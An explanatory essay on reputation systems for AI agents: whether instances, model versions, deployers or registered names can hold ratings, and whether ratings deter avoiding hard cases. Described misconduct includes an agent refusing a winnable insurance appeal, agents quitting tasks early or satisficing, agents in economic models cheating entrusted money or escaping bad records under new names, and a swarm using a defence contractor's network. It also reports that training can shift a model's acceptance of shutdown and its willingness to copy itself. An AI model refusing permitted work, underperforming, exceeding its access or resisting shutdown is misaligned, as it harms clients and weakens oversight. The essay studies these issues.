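# Reputation for AI agents: whether instances, model versions or developers can hold it, and whether it discourages avoiding hard cases

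## What reputation does and what it means to avoid hard cases

A reputation is a record of past conduct that people consult before they decide whom to deal with. Online marketplaces depend on such records. Buyers rate sellers, passengers rate drivers, and a good record brings more work and often a better price. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, now do work that people used to be hired to do, and there are proposals to rate them the same way. Rating agents this way has two problems. Whoever runs an agent can copy it, close it and replace it in seconds, so a bad rating may not reach anyone who can act on it. An agent can also keep its rating high by turning down work it would probably fail at.

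In an invented but ordinary case, a small company sells a service called AppealDesk, whose agent writes appeals for patients when a health insurer refuses to pay. A client uploads a difficult file. The doctor prescribed an expensive drug for a use not on its label, and the policy contains an unclear exclusion. The agent reads the file, replies that it cannot help with this appeal, and ends the conversation. Five minutes later the server shuts down that copy of the agent. Three weeks later, a friend who works in hospital billing tells the client that appeals like this one often succeed, and the client leaves an angry one-star review.

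The complaint can't reach the copy that turned the file away, because that copy no longer exists. The name AppealDesk and the company still do, but the company may not read its complaints and may have since moved to a newer model. The firm that trained the model will probably never hear of the file. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a harsher case, in which a swarm of agents improves a household's internet connection by using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents are gone and nobody claims the agent that approved the plan. Some agents last, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) also describes agents that come and go "within seconds".

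### Informing customers and punishing the holder

Reputation informs the next customer and rewards or punishes whoever holds the record. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) illustrates both effects with a ride-hailing driver. A low rating puts passengers off, and the platform removes the driver if the rating falls below a certain threshold.

Which job matters more depends on why quality varies (Jurca and Faltings, 2011, *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*). A web service runs the same program for every request, so differences in clients' results are due to chance, and the next client can use their ratings to judge how good the program is. A barber decides how much care to take with each customer and gets paid either way, so he is tempted to hurry. Ratings then have to make a sloppy shave lose him more business than the time saved is worth.

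An AI agent fits neither picture well. The same model serves every AppealDesk client, as with the web service. But whether a client gets a letter or is turned away depends on how hard their file is, not on chance. An average rating that comes mostly from easy files is therefore of little use to the next person with a hard one. Somebody or something also set the policy of turning hard files away, so there is something for a sanction to correct, as with the barber.

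A sanction also needs a record worth keeping. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that attracts future business. In its model, the volume of work that customers entrust to the agent, v(F, M), rises with both the reputation level F and the maturity M, which is the amount of evidence behind that level. A 4.8 rating from six thousand clients has the same F as a 4.8 from six, but it is worth much more because its M is higher. A *reputational sanction* is a loss of future work, price or access that follows from a bad record. The *holder* of a reputation is the entity that the track record belongs to and that gains or loses business because of it.

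### How a sanction could change behaviour

One way reputation can work is through anticipation, when the holder takes a hard case because it foresees a bad review for avoiding it. This works only if the holder expects to still be in business later. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated a gig market with such holders. Their language-model agents bid for jobs over many rounds, see the results of recent rounds, and have a public reputation for each type of task. The agents responded to what clients valued. When Chiu and colleagues made clients give more weight to price and less to reputation, average bids fell from just over nine-tenths of the posted budget to about two-thirds or less.

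But reputation was a weak incentive for quality in that market. Under a flat fee, agents benefited from good work only through later jobs. When the fee depended on quality, average client utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66. The market is simplified, and its agents keep their names and recent history for the whole run, whereas AppealDesk's Monday copy handled a single file and had no later round in which to benefit from good work.

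Reputation can also work through learning, when the holder suffers a sanction and behaves differently afterwards. Hu and colleagues, who list eight preconditions for a working reputation system, think that language-model agents largely lack the capacity to learn this way. A model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while it runs. A lesson lasts only for the conversation unless somebody stores it in an outside memory, which the operator can wipe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for agents, treats it as unknown whether signals of disapproval change an agent's later conduct, and says the answer may differ for a sub-agent that exists for one task.

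Selection does not depend on the agent responding to its reputation. Customers go elsewhere, the company rewrites the agent's instructions or rents another model, or the firm that trained the model uses the failures to train the next one. Arbel and colleagues rely partly on selection in their proposal for companies that people own and AI agents run. Such companies have an incentive to choose reliable subordinates, and those whose managers choose badly eventually run out of money and computing power, while the better-run ones remain. Selection could work on AppealDesk even though no copy of the agent ever learns of the complaint. But it requires a person or firm that reads the record, loses something because of it, and can change which agent is used or how it is instructed or trained.

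Reputation also favours whatever behaviour improves an agent's record. If the record leaves out declined files, customers who choose by rating will tend to choose agents that decline.

### The possible holders

"The agent" in the AppealDesk story is several things at once, and each is a candidate for holding the record.

| Term | Meaning | In the AppealDesk case |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy of an agent, with its own context, which ends when the session or task ends | The copy that read the file on Monday |
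| Scaffold | The prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model that turn it into an agent | The company's instructions on which appeals to take, its letter templates and its policy search |
| Model version | One fixed set of trained weights, with a dated or numbered name, that many instances run at once | The model AppealDesk rents, which other products use too |
| Developer | The organisation that trains a model and releases its versions | The AI company that trained the model |
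| Deployer | The person or organisation that builds an agent on a model and offers it to users | The small company that sells AppealDesk |
| Registered identity | A lasting name or account that collects an agent's ratings, whatever runs behind it | The AppealDesk listing, with its stars |

A developer releases several model versions, many deployers build scaffolds around each version, and each scaffold starts many instances. The registered identity can stay the same while everything behind it changes. Ratings need a lasting identity because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, an agent with a bad history can otherwise return under a new one.

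The client cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model's weights or from a line in the company's prompt telling the agent to take only strong cases. Measurements on programming tasks suggest that both the model and the setup around it matter. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu et al., 2026) tested six models in five scaffolds on 100 large programming tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5 completed 26.3% of the required sections in the Claude Code scaffold and 16.2% in OpenCode. Across the models that ran in every scaffold, the choice of model made about 2.6 times as much difference as the choice of scaffold. A rating of the model would therefore be more informative on these tasks than a rating of the scaffold, but either one alone would mislead.

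Technical facts don't determine who holds a reputation, either. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes three ways a market can treat the same copied agent. The copy can enter as a new supplier with its own duties and pay. It can be a temporary worker with no account, which performs one task under licence from the original's owner and then disappears. Or it can be a successor that shares the original's outstanding duty but not its money or later history. In a simulation, the copy did the same task and left an identical technical trace under all three, so whoever writes the market's rules decides whether a bad record follows the copy.

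### The forms that avoidance takes

*Hard-case avoidance* means declining, abandoning, diverting or never accepting tasks that are likely to fail, when the agent should have attempted them. Open refusal, as in the AppealDesk case, is the easiest form to notice because the client receives a message.

Choosing among offered tasks is a less visible way to avoid hard cases. In the market Chiu and colleagues built, each agent submits a ranked list of the jobs it wants and receives no performance score for jobs it leaves off. A deployer can also filter out hard cases before they reach the agent. If AppealDesk's web form screened out every off-label drug, the agent would never receive a hard file and could truthfully report that it had refused none.

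An agent can also accept the work and give up early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn their abilities into reusable programs that take little compute to run, found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked its task complete early in the run. The model once delivered a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens (the units of text models read and write) left in its budget.

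Passing a task to a person is harder to judge, because it is often the right choice in doubtful cases. The sensible rule is to escalate when the expected harm from an error outweighs the value of the person's time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. It found that their thresholds for escalating differ widely, even within one model family, and that model size has no consistent effect. Escalation becomes avoidance when an agent improves its record by handing a person work that the agent should have done.

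The least visible way to avoid a hard case is to answer an easier question. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider a design that meets the requirement, then accept one that doesn't as good enough. In one example, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash considered the right design, committed to another before writing any code, and failed two of 69 tests. AppealDesk's equivalent would be a fluent letter that never mentions the exclusion.

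Most of the agents that Peng and colleagues studied failed at hard tasks without avoiding them. They sorted the failures of 28 combinations of model and scaffold, and told their automated judge to flag any agent that called a task too large and submitted only part of it. The judge's label for this behaviour was misjudged scope, which was the largest or joint-largest problem in understanding the requirements for 27 of the 28 combinations. But that label also covers agents that attempted too much, and far more failures came from overlooking relevant code elsewhere in the system. Stopping early contributed comparatively little.

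### When declining is right

A *warranted refusal* is declining a task that is harmful, unauthorised or beyond the agent's competence. The boundary with avoidance is not always clean.

*Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that must code five invoices, with the goal of completing 100% of the queue. One invoice has no contract, and the rules say to suspend it. The agent has a tool that would force the invoice through, but the rules forbid using it. The correct run ends at 80%, and a plain completion score would rank it below a run that broke the rule. If the rules also allowed the agent to ask the purchasing department for the missing contract, and one message would have produced it, suspending the invoice without asking would start to look like avoidance.

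The other borderline case is the task that seems to be going badly. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a policy of stopping whenever the model predicts that it cannot finish. Stopping saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on runs that would have failed, but it lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because the agent also stopped on tasks it would have completed. When it stops, the agent cannot tell these tasks from the hopeless ones. A deployer that pays for the tokens may find this worthwhile. The client with the off-label drug has different stakes, since a lost appeal may cost little and a successful one gets the treatment paid for. A one-in-five chance of winning also does not put an appeal beyond the agent's competence if a skilled human adviser would do no better.

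A serious objection to worrying about avoidance is that agents in tests mostly make the opposite mistake, attempting tasks they should decline. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly declared a solvable one impossible in 1 of 1,440. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks, one to carry out and a matching one to decline, and average accuracy on the pairs was 45.7%. The tasks that all 17 models got right made up 36% of those that called for action but only 9% of those that called for restraint. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) finds that running an impossible task to failure costs 2.3 to 5 times as much as stopping early. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) finds that more thinking barely helps, and concludes that agents need to be told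 that declining is a valid outcome.

These results are evidence against the idea that today's models shirk by nature. They are weaker evidence about an agent with a rating to protect, because in the tests no deployer chooses the work or depends on ratings for income. They do rule out a record that penalises every refusal, because agents already refuse too rarely and such a record would push them to refuse even less. It would also penalise the agent that suspended the invoice along with the one that abandoned the appeal.

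The client's one-star review therefore raises two questions. First, who can hold the record it is added to, meaning who can both lose something because of that record and change how the next hard file is handled? Second, does the record count only the appeals AppealDesk wrote, or also the ones it turned away?

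## Whether a single instance can hold a reputation

The copy of AppealDesk's agent that turned the file away made the decision, but Hu and colleagues argue that blaming it is pointless. They also argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents at all, even when the ratings belong to a lasting name. They reason that a reputation needs eight conditions, that language-model agents have four features that break these conditions, and that a rating of an agent therefore neither predicts nor corrects its conduct. The argument is strong for the single copy, but the general version relies on the premise that a sanction works only on something that can feel it, which is probably false.

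### The eight preconditions and the four features

Hu and colleagues picture reputation as a loop. An agent acts, people judge what it did, the judgments add up to a record, and the record decides who gets the next job. For the loop to work, they say, eight things must be true:

1. **Persistent identity.** The rated entity still exists when people use its ratings.
2. **Behavioural continuity.** Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
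3. **Iteration.** It keeps dealing with others, so it has a future to protect.
4. **Memory.** Both the entity and the community remember what happened.
5. **Observability.** Third parties can see the behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
6. **Sanction sensitivity.** The entity experiences a bad record as a cost and acts differently because of it.
7. **Costly identity.** Starting again under a new identity is expensive.
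8. **Social learning.** Others see what happened to the offender and adjust.

For observability, Hu and colleagues use a formula from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who study how cooperation evolves. Strangers go on helping each other only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, q has to be above a quarter.

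Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which lasts, suffers and is hard to duplicate. Agents have no body, and four features follow from this. An agent is a *modular assemblage* of weights, control code, memory store, prompts, tool permissions and current context, and its operator can swap any of these without changing its name. It has a *fluid persona*, because one line in a prompt can give it a different character. Its *memory is detachable*, because anything it remembers between sessions sits in a store that other people control. Attackers can tamper with that store too, and Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories with 98.2% success using only ordinary queries. Finally, agents are *trivially fungible*, so anyone who runs one can easily copy or discard it.

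Because an AI instance's parts can be swapped and it can be copied freely, it lacks an identity that persists and is hard to replace. Its swappable parts and fluid persona also prevent continuity and repeated interaction with the same agent, and they make its observed behaviour a poor guide to its later behaviour. Detachable memory and free copying undermine its ability to remember past interactions, its sensitivity to sanctions, and social learning.

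The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in recall between them. Legal thinkers have variously proposed treating each state as a person, treating the states as symptoms, or holding the one body responsible, and courts have not settled on any of these. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving such a person a credit score, and think the agent is the harder case because its copies don't share a body. The comparison helps more with guilt than with credit, because a court has to decide who committed the act, while a lender only has to know how often the loans get repaid.

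### Three kinds of instance

How many of the conditions fail depends on the setup. A one-off chat instance handles one conversation and ends, like AppealDesk's Monday copy. An agent with lasting external memory writes notes to a store and reads them in later sessions. Strictly, such an agent is a series of instances that share a store, since each instance still ends with its session. A thousand parallel copies run at the same time on one model version and one scaffold, but share no memory.

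| Precondition | One-off chat instance | Agent with lasting memory | Thousand parallel copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Fails: it ends before the rating arrives | Weakens: the notes last, but the operator can change the model that reads them | Fails: the rated copy ends like any other |
| Behavioural continuity | Fails: it has no later conduct to predict | Weakens: new notes and new models shift its behaviour | Holds across the group: one copy's conduct predicts the others' |
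| Iteration | Fails: it does one job | Holds while the operator keeps the store | Fails for each copy, though clients keep meeting the group |
| Memory | Fails: only the client remembers | Weakens: the operator can wipe or edit the notes | Fails: each copy knows only its own conversation |
| Observability | Weakens: the client sees the refusal but not the prompt or model behind it | Weakens for the same reason | Weakens, though pooled ratings show a pattern sooner |
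| Sanction sensitivity | Fails: the sanction comes too late | Weakens: a bad review can enter the notes, with uncertain effect | Fails: no copy hears of it |
| Costly identity | Fails: a new copy costs almost nothing | Fails: the operator can move the notes to a new name | Fails: a new copy costs almost nothing |
| Social learning | Fails: other instances never hear of the case | Weakens: it learns of others' fate only if someone supplies the news | Fails: the copies don't hear of each other |

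For the one-off instance only observability survives, and no better rating system could restore the rest.

Running copies in parallel undermines prediction less than Hu and colleagues suggest. A thousand copies have the same weights and prompt, so if one turns away an off-label appeal, the others will probably turn away similar ones. A client could infer much less from one human case worker's refusal, because human workers differ from each other. A copy's rating is informative about the setup all the copies share, rather than about that copy in particular.

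Only the agent with memory, of the three, might hold a record of its own, and it depends on its operator for that. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates weak persistence, where each ingredient of an identity appears at some point in a stretch of time, from strong persistence, where all are present together. The distinction matters for sanctions because AppealDesk's store could contain a note about the angry review that had no effect if the software failed to retrieve it when the next off-label file came in. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose identity survives fresh conversations, covers setups in which authorised changes can update that identity or roll it back. An operator who rolled it back could also remove what the agent had learned from a bad review.

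### A measured identity of zero

Hu and colleagues rely on *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) for evidence that agents cannot keep a stable identity. Perrier and Bennett gave a name and a role to agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and scored them on five measures. To measure one of these, identifiability, they started the agent many times from the same prompt, asked it who it was, and calculated the share of answers that fell within a set distance of the expected description. The score was zero in all five experiments.

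The agent did better on the other measures. It scored full marks for recalling earlier facts within a session in three of the five experiments, for keeping the same self-description across sessions in three, and for answering reworded questions consistently in four. Perrier and Bennett say that the zero does not mean the agent has no identity at all, and that a less strict measure could be used. The strict measure also tests for something that a reputation doesn't require. A taxi driver who forgot the name on his licence would still have a rating, because the platform knows which driver he is.

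### Whether agents respond to being rated

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result in favour of agent reputations. In its system, RepuNet, agents write an assessment of each partner and give a score from −1 to 1. They can share these assessments as gossip, and after each meeting they decide whether to keep the partner. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents, some prompted to be public-spirited and some selfish, played three games, with five runs of each. The games were a voluntary energy-saving scheme, an investment game and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

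| Share of cooperative choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These effects are large. Hu and colleagues reply that RepuNet works because its designers supplied the preconditions, and they have a point. The agents keep their names, model and memories throughout, and nobody tampers with them, so RepuNet is the lasting-memory case under ideal conditions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) adds that RepuNet depends on seeding the population with altruistic agents.

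A newer model in a more commercial setting responded much less. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), four GPT-5.1 experts competed for four GPT-5.1 customers over 16 rounds. Each customer had a big problem or a small one, and only the expert knew which. The cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. Giving the cheap treatment for a big problem is close to avoiding a hard case, since the customer pays and the problem remains.

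In some markets customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, and in others they could not. Recognition often reduced under-treatment slightly, but it tended to increase unnecessary expensive treatment and had no consistent effect on overall welfare. The experts' instructions had a much larger effect. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to dislike unequal outcomes, under-treatment almost disappeared, although over-treatment rose. These markets made it hard for reputation to work, because each customer knew only its own dealings and everyone knew which round was the last. Standard theory predicts no effect under those rules. Even so, reputation helps more reliably in comparable experiments with people.

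Field evidence also comes from Moltbook, a social network where the posts and votes come from AI agents with lasting accounts and memory. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether each batch was more like the highest-scoring posts in the previous batch and less like the lowest-scoring ones. On average it was neither, and the results were similar when they shuffled the scores at random.

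In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the same network, reporting that agents respond strongly to upvotes. Part of their evidence is that 71% of 9,214 agents strayed further from their stated persona after their most popular post. But straying from a persona is different from learning what earns votes. Agents on Moltbook drifted from their personas over time anyway, and 57% of all posts in the data were automated token-trading messages, most of them from a single day. These messages may account for some of the drift. Li and colleagues' test is more direct, but it still covers only votes, and agents don't lose work or money over votes.

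*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) gives a reason why penalties might not work. The theory behind them assumes a seller who works out the best response to the rules. A language model responds to the wording of its prompt, so a penalty large enough to deter such a seller may not change the model's behavior.

### Whether a sanction has to hurt

Much of the argument depends on sanction sensitivity. Hu and colleagues write that "exclusion must hurt", and cite brain studies in which social rejection activates a region involved in physical pain. They illustrate the point with a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent produces remorseful text and promises to reform, but the lesson is lost when the context resets.

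The thought experiment shows that a sanction must leave a lasting change, but not that anything must feel the sanction. If a note survived the reset and altered the agent's next decision, the jail would have worked whether or not the agent felt pain.

Selection requires even less than that. The formula q > c/b is part of an evolutionary account of cooperation, in which strategies that earn more become more common and nobody has to mind losing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games of the prisoner's-dilemma type. With no mechanism in place, all six models defected throughout. The study then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile, namely repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. Finally, it applied selection by simulating a population in which a model's share grows when it earns more than average. Cooperation rose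 by a significant margin because the mix of models changed, although no model had learned or suffered anything. Contracts and mediators worked best, so the result supports selection in general more than it supports reputation.

Hu and colleagues consider removing bad agents from the market, but reject the idea because the same configuration can be running again within seconds, writing that "one cannot incapacitate a pattern". But clients can make a pattern run less often. If they leave AppealDesk, the company starts fewer copies, or none if enough of them leave.

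Hu and colleagues also address the objection that companies have no bodies, yet company reputations work. They reply that the people behind a company suffer the consequences, since shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. This reply concedes more than they seem to notice. If it is enough that those people suffer, then an agent with a record need not feel anything itself, provided that somebody who does can change how it behaves. They accept that most of today's agents have such an operator, though they expect some future agents to have none.

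None of this shows that a single instance can hold a reputation. Selection acts on whatever persists and can become more or less common, which here is the setup that produces the copies. AppealDesk's Monday copy would have shut down five minutes later even if it had written a perfect letter.

### Continual learning and the fluidity of people

One objection is that future models may keep learning while in use, so a sanction could change their weights. Hu and colleagues answer that this would partly repair an agent's memory but make its behaviour less stable, and that its parts could still be swapped and the agent copied freely. They are right about copying, but their argument about stability would also count against reputations for people, who change as they learn from criticism, and a working reputation system is supposed to change them.

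Agent identity differs in kind from human identity, though some object that human identity is fluid too. Nobody can run a person in parallel, copy them for free, reset them to an earlier state or secretly put someone else behind their name. Hu and colleagues' argument is sound on this point, and it doesn't depend on what agents feel.

### Training an instance to identify with its successors

People care about next year's losses because they expect to bear them. An instance that treated later copies as itself might avoid a bad rating for a similar reason. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas and co-authors, in which shifting a model's idea of itself between the instance, the weights, the persona and the whole scaffolded system reportedly changed its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. Douglas and co-authors want to help AI systems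 form coherent, cooperative self-models, but Hu and colleagues object that even a coherent persona is only a persona.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, measured the effects of a similar intervention. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-descriptions, such as "you are your weight file" or "you are this running process". The dialogues contained no preferences or goals. They then gave the models hypothetical choices.

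| Response | Untrained | Trained to identify with its weights | Trained to identify with its instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an identical deployment itself | under 1% | 70% | 0% |
| Accepts shutdown and replacement by an identical deployment | 47% | 74% | 11% |
| Approves making an unneeded copy of itself | 15% | 53% | 24% |

So a developer can train an instance to have a stake in its successors, at least in its stated choices. Hao and Ho did not test whether a model trained this way would work harder to protect a shared rating. They used one training run per variant and multiple-choice scenarios, so real behaviour could differ. Such training also calls for caution, because a developer who trained models to identify with their weights, hoping they would care about the ratings of later copies, might also make them more willing to replicate.

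### Why the bad rating misses the refusal

AppealDesk's Monday copy declined the off-label appeal because of either its training or the company's prompt, and both were in place before the client uploaded the file. The one-star review came three weeks later, too late to change that decision, and the copy made no later decisions that the review could have influenced.

An instance's weights and the context it has when the file arrives are the only things that can lead it to take a hard case. The company could add a line to the prompt saying that clients complain when the service turns away appeals that later succeed, and the next copy might then write the letter. That copy would behave differently because someone at the company had read a bad review and edited the prompt, even though the copy had never received a bad review itself.

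## Registered agent names and the cost of starting again

The client can still leave a review under the name AppealDesk after the copy that turned the file away is gone. Whether the review matters depends on what the owner can do with the name, such as change what runs behind it, sell it, or drop it and register another.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a prominent attempt to give agents lasting names. It is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single company can edit. The first draft appeared in August 2025, and the system went live in January 2026. It is meant for agents that deal with strangers without a platform to vouch for either side.

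### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 has three registries, which are programs on the blockchain whose entries anyone can read.

Whoever registers an agent in the identity registry receives a numbered token, which points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where clients can reach it. The token's holder owns the agent and can rewrite the file, appoint managers, direct the agent's earnings to another wallet and sell the token.

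Clients post feedback to the reputation registry as a number and can add two tags for what it measures, such as quality or uptime. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the version now running, in which anyone except an agent's owner and managers may rate it. Reviewers don't need to have hired or even contacted the agent. They can withdraw a rating, which flags it without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply. The registry returns an average for the reviewers and tags each reader chooses, so there is no official score.

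Earlier drafts were stricter about who could leave a review. In the first, the agent authorised a client to rate it when it accepted the client's task. A later draft from Ethereum required a signature from the agent's owner or manager. In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, critics asked to remove the signature requirement, arguing that it discouraged feedback without stopping fake reviewers. The version now in use doesn't require it. This matters for avoidance. Under the first draft, AppealDesk's client could not have left a review, because the agent had not accepted the file.

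The validation registry is for independent checks. In the later draft, the owner or a manager asks a validator to check a piece of work, for instance by running the job again, and the validator posts a verdict. The owner decides which work to send, so they can leave out the bad jobs. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of this registry on the three blockchains they studied.

When an owner sells the token, the ratings stay with its number, so the buyer gets the whole record. The registry clears the payment wallet, so the seller stops receiving the income. Because the sale is public, a careful client could ignore earlier ratings, but the ordinary average includes them.

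### Why newcomers have to pay dues

An owner with a bad record can also abandon the token and register a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models this move in a large community whose members keep meeting strangers, can gain by cheating them, and can change names for free. If members treat a newcomer as well as someone with a spotless record, the threat of a bad record deters nobody, because a cheat loses nothing by coming back as a newcomer.

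So members have to treat newcomers worse until the newcomers have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and they proved that no other stable arrangement in their model produces much more cooperation. The dues have to at least equal the gain from cheating. If cheating once brings in 35, someone who takes a new name has to lose at least 35 in business before that name is as good as the old one. Honest newcomers lose business too, because members cannot tell them from returning cheats. An entry fee would let members trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out people who could not afford it.

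Proposals for rating agents put newcomers at a disadvantage in several ways. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that new agents could post larger deposits or start on tasks sealed off from real systems. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Cairn gives an unrated agent a score of 0.5 with a confidence of zero, and leaves it out of recommendations until the confidence reaches 0.3.

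An owner loses little by starting again under a new name. Cairn calculates confidence as n/(n + 3), where n is the total weight of an agent's ratings after allowing for their age, so two fresh ratings at full weight bring a new name to 0.4. Ratings also lose half their weight every three days, so an owner can escape a bad record by waiting. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents that turned bad lost most of their work, drew customers again as the record faded, and then got caught again.

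### When cheating pays

Gatta and colleagues' model shows how large the dues and penalties have to be. The reputation level F and the maturity M both range from 0 to 1, and if either is zero, so is v, the value of the work entrusted to the agent. In each period the agent either does the work honestly for a fee or keeps part of what customers entrusted to it, then continues under its damaged name or a new one. The clearest case is an agent that manages its customers' money and steals it.

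Gatta and colleagues first ask when cheating pays within a single period. It does when

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value of the work entrusted to the agent this period | 100 |
| θ | Share of that value a cheat can keep | 0.5 |
| f | Fee an honest agent earns per unit of value | 0.05 |
| κS | Stake, a deposit per unit of value that the agent forfeits if it cheats | 0 or 0.4 |
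| a | Cost of tying up each unit of the deposit | 0.05 |
| κR | Fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating | 10 |

Without a stake, a cheating agent takes 50, gives up a fee of 5 and pays 10 to start again, for a net gain of 35. With κS at 0.4, the agent must deposit 40. It forfeits the 40 if it cheats, whereas an honest agent pays only 2 to keep the money tied up, so the stake makes cheating 38 less attractive and turns the gain of 35 into a loss of 3. The break-even stake is about 37% of the entrusted value, which is a large deposit for a business that earns 5% in fees.

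Even then the margin is small, because the formula leaves out the effort and computing a cheat saves by not doing the work. If those savings are worth more than 3, cheating is still more profitable this period.

This is a myopic test. It counts only this period's money and ignores everything the agent could have earned later under its old name.

### Why a high reputation can tempt

The full model adds the future through a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, which is the value today of one unit earned next period. Gatta and colleagues suggest setting β closer to 1 when clients arrive more often. They write V(F, M) for the most an agent can earn over its lifetime from a given record. The agent then compares two totals:

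- **Cheating:** (θ − κS)v − κR, plus β times the V of the record it has after cheating.
- **Honesty:** fv, minus the cost of the stake and of the effort, plus β times the V of the record it has after honest work.

Gatta and colleagues prove that V never falls when F or M rises, so a better record is always worth having. But a better record also brings in more work, and so more to steal. Either effect can be larger, so the temptation to cheat can rise or fall with reputation. When each job barely changes the record and there is no stake, the temptation rises with reputation if θ, what a cheat takes once from each unit of work, is greater than f/(1 − β), the value today of earning the fee on that unit forever.

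In the example figures, a better reputation can make an agent less or more reliable, depending on β. Suppose there is no stake and a new name attracts only 1 unit of work per period. With β at 0.8, earning the fee forever is worth 0.25 per unit, against 0.5 for stealing once. For an agent entrusted with 20 units, honesty is worth 5 and cheating 0.2, but at 100 units honesty is worth 25 and cheating about 40. Cheating becomes the better choice at about 39 units, so the agent stays honest until its good record has brought in that much work, then cheats. With β at 0.95, earning the fee forever is worth 1 per unit. Honesty at 100 units is then worth 100 and cheating about 41, and a better reputation makes the agent more reliable.

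The dues also matter here, because if a new name could attract 80 units of work at once, the patient agent (β = 0.95) would do best by taking a new name and cheating in every period. It would earn about 610 that way, compared with 100 from honesty.

A stake helps prevent cheating but can reduce honest agents' effort. Gatta and colleagues find that when records change slowly, a larger stake never increases the number of situations in which cheating is the better choice. They also find that a larger stake never raises the effort of honest agents and can lower it, because money tied up in deposits makes extra business less profitable. Effort also tends to fall as F rises, since an agent with a near-perfect score has little to gain from doing better. It tends to rise with M, because a long record makes any improvement in the score worth more. Gatta and colleagues advise setting the stake no higher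 than it takes to prevent cheating.

ERC-8004 leaves deposits to other systems. One contributor to the forum discussion proposed adding them, with larger deposits for more valuable tasks. After a complaint, independent validators would decide whether the agent had underperformed or acted in bad faith. If it had, the system would destroy part of the deposit and pay the rest to the client. Deposits would also make new names expensive, since each name would need its own.

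### Three ways to escape or borrow a record

The simplest way to avoid being held to a record is to keep the agent's name and change the system running under it. An AI developer in the *ERC-8004* thread was concerned that the language model is not part of an agent's signature, although different models can behave very differently. Another post in the thread adds that the standard provides no way to verify that a running agent follows its declared description. AppealDesk could switch to a cheaper model and keep all its star ratings. The model's provider could also update it without AppealDesk doing anything.

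Selling the name is an extreme form of the same swap. A contributor who wrote Ethereum's royalty standard for digital collectibles imagined buying the token of a trading agent with a score of 100 and past profits of 200%. The buyer runs the same software, but the market moves differently, and the buyer gains only 20% or loses money. He concluded that people would come to distrust the ratings. That goes too far, since an average can be informative even when single results vary, but he is right that the buyer of a token gets the reviews without necessarily getting what earned them.

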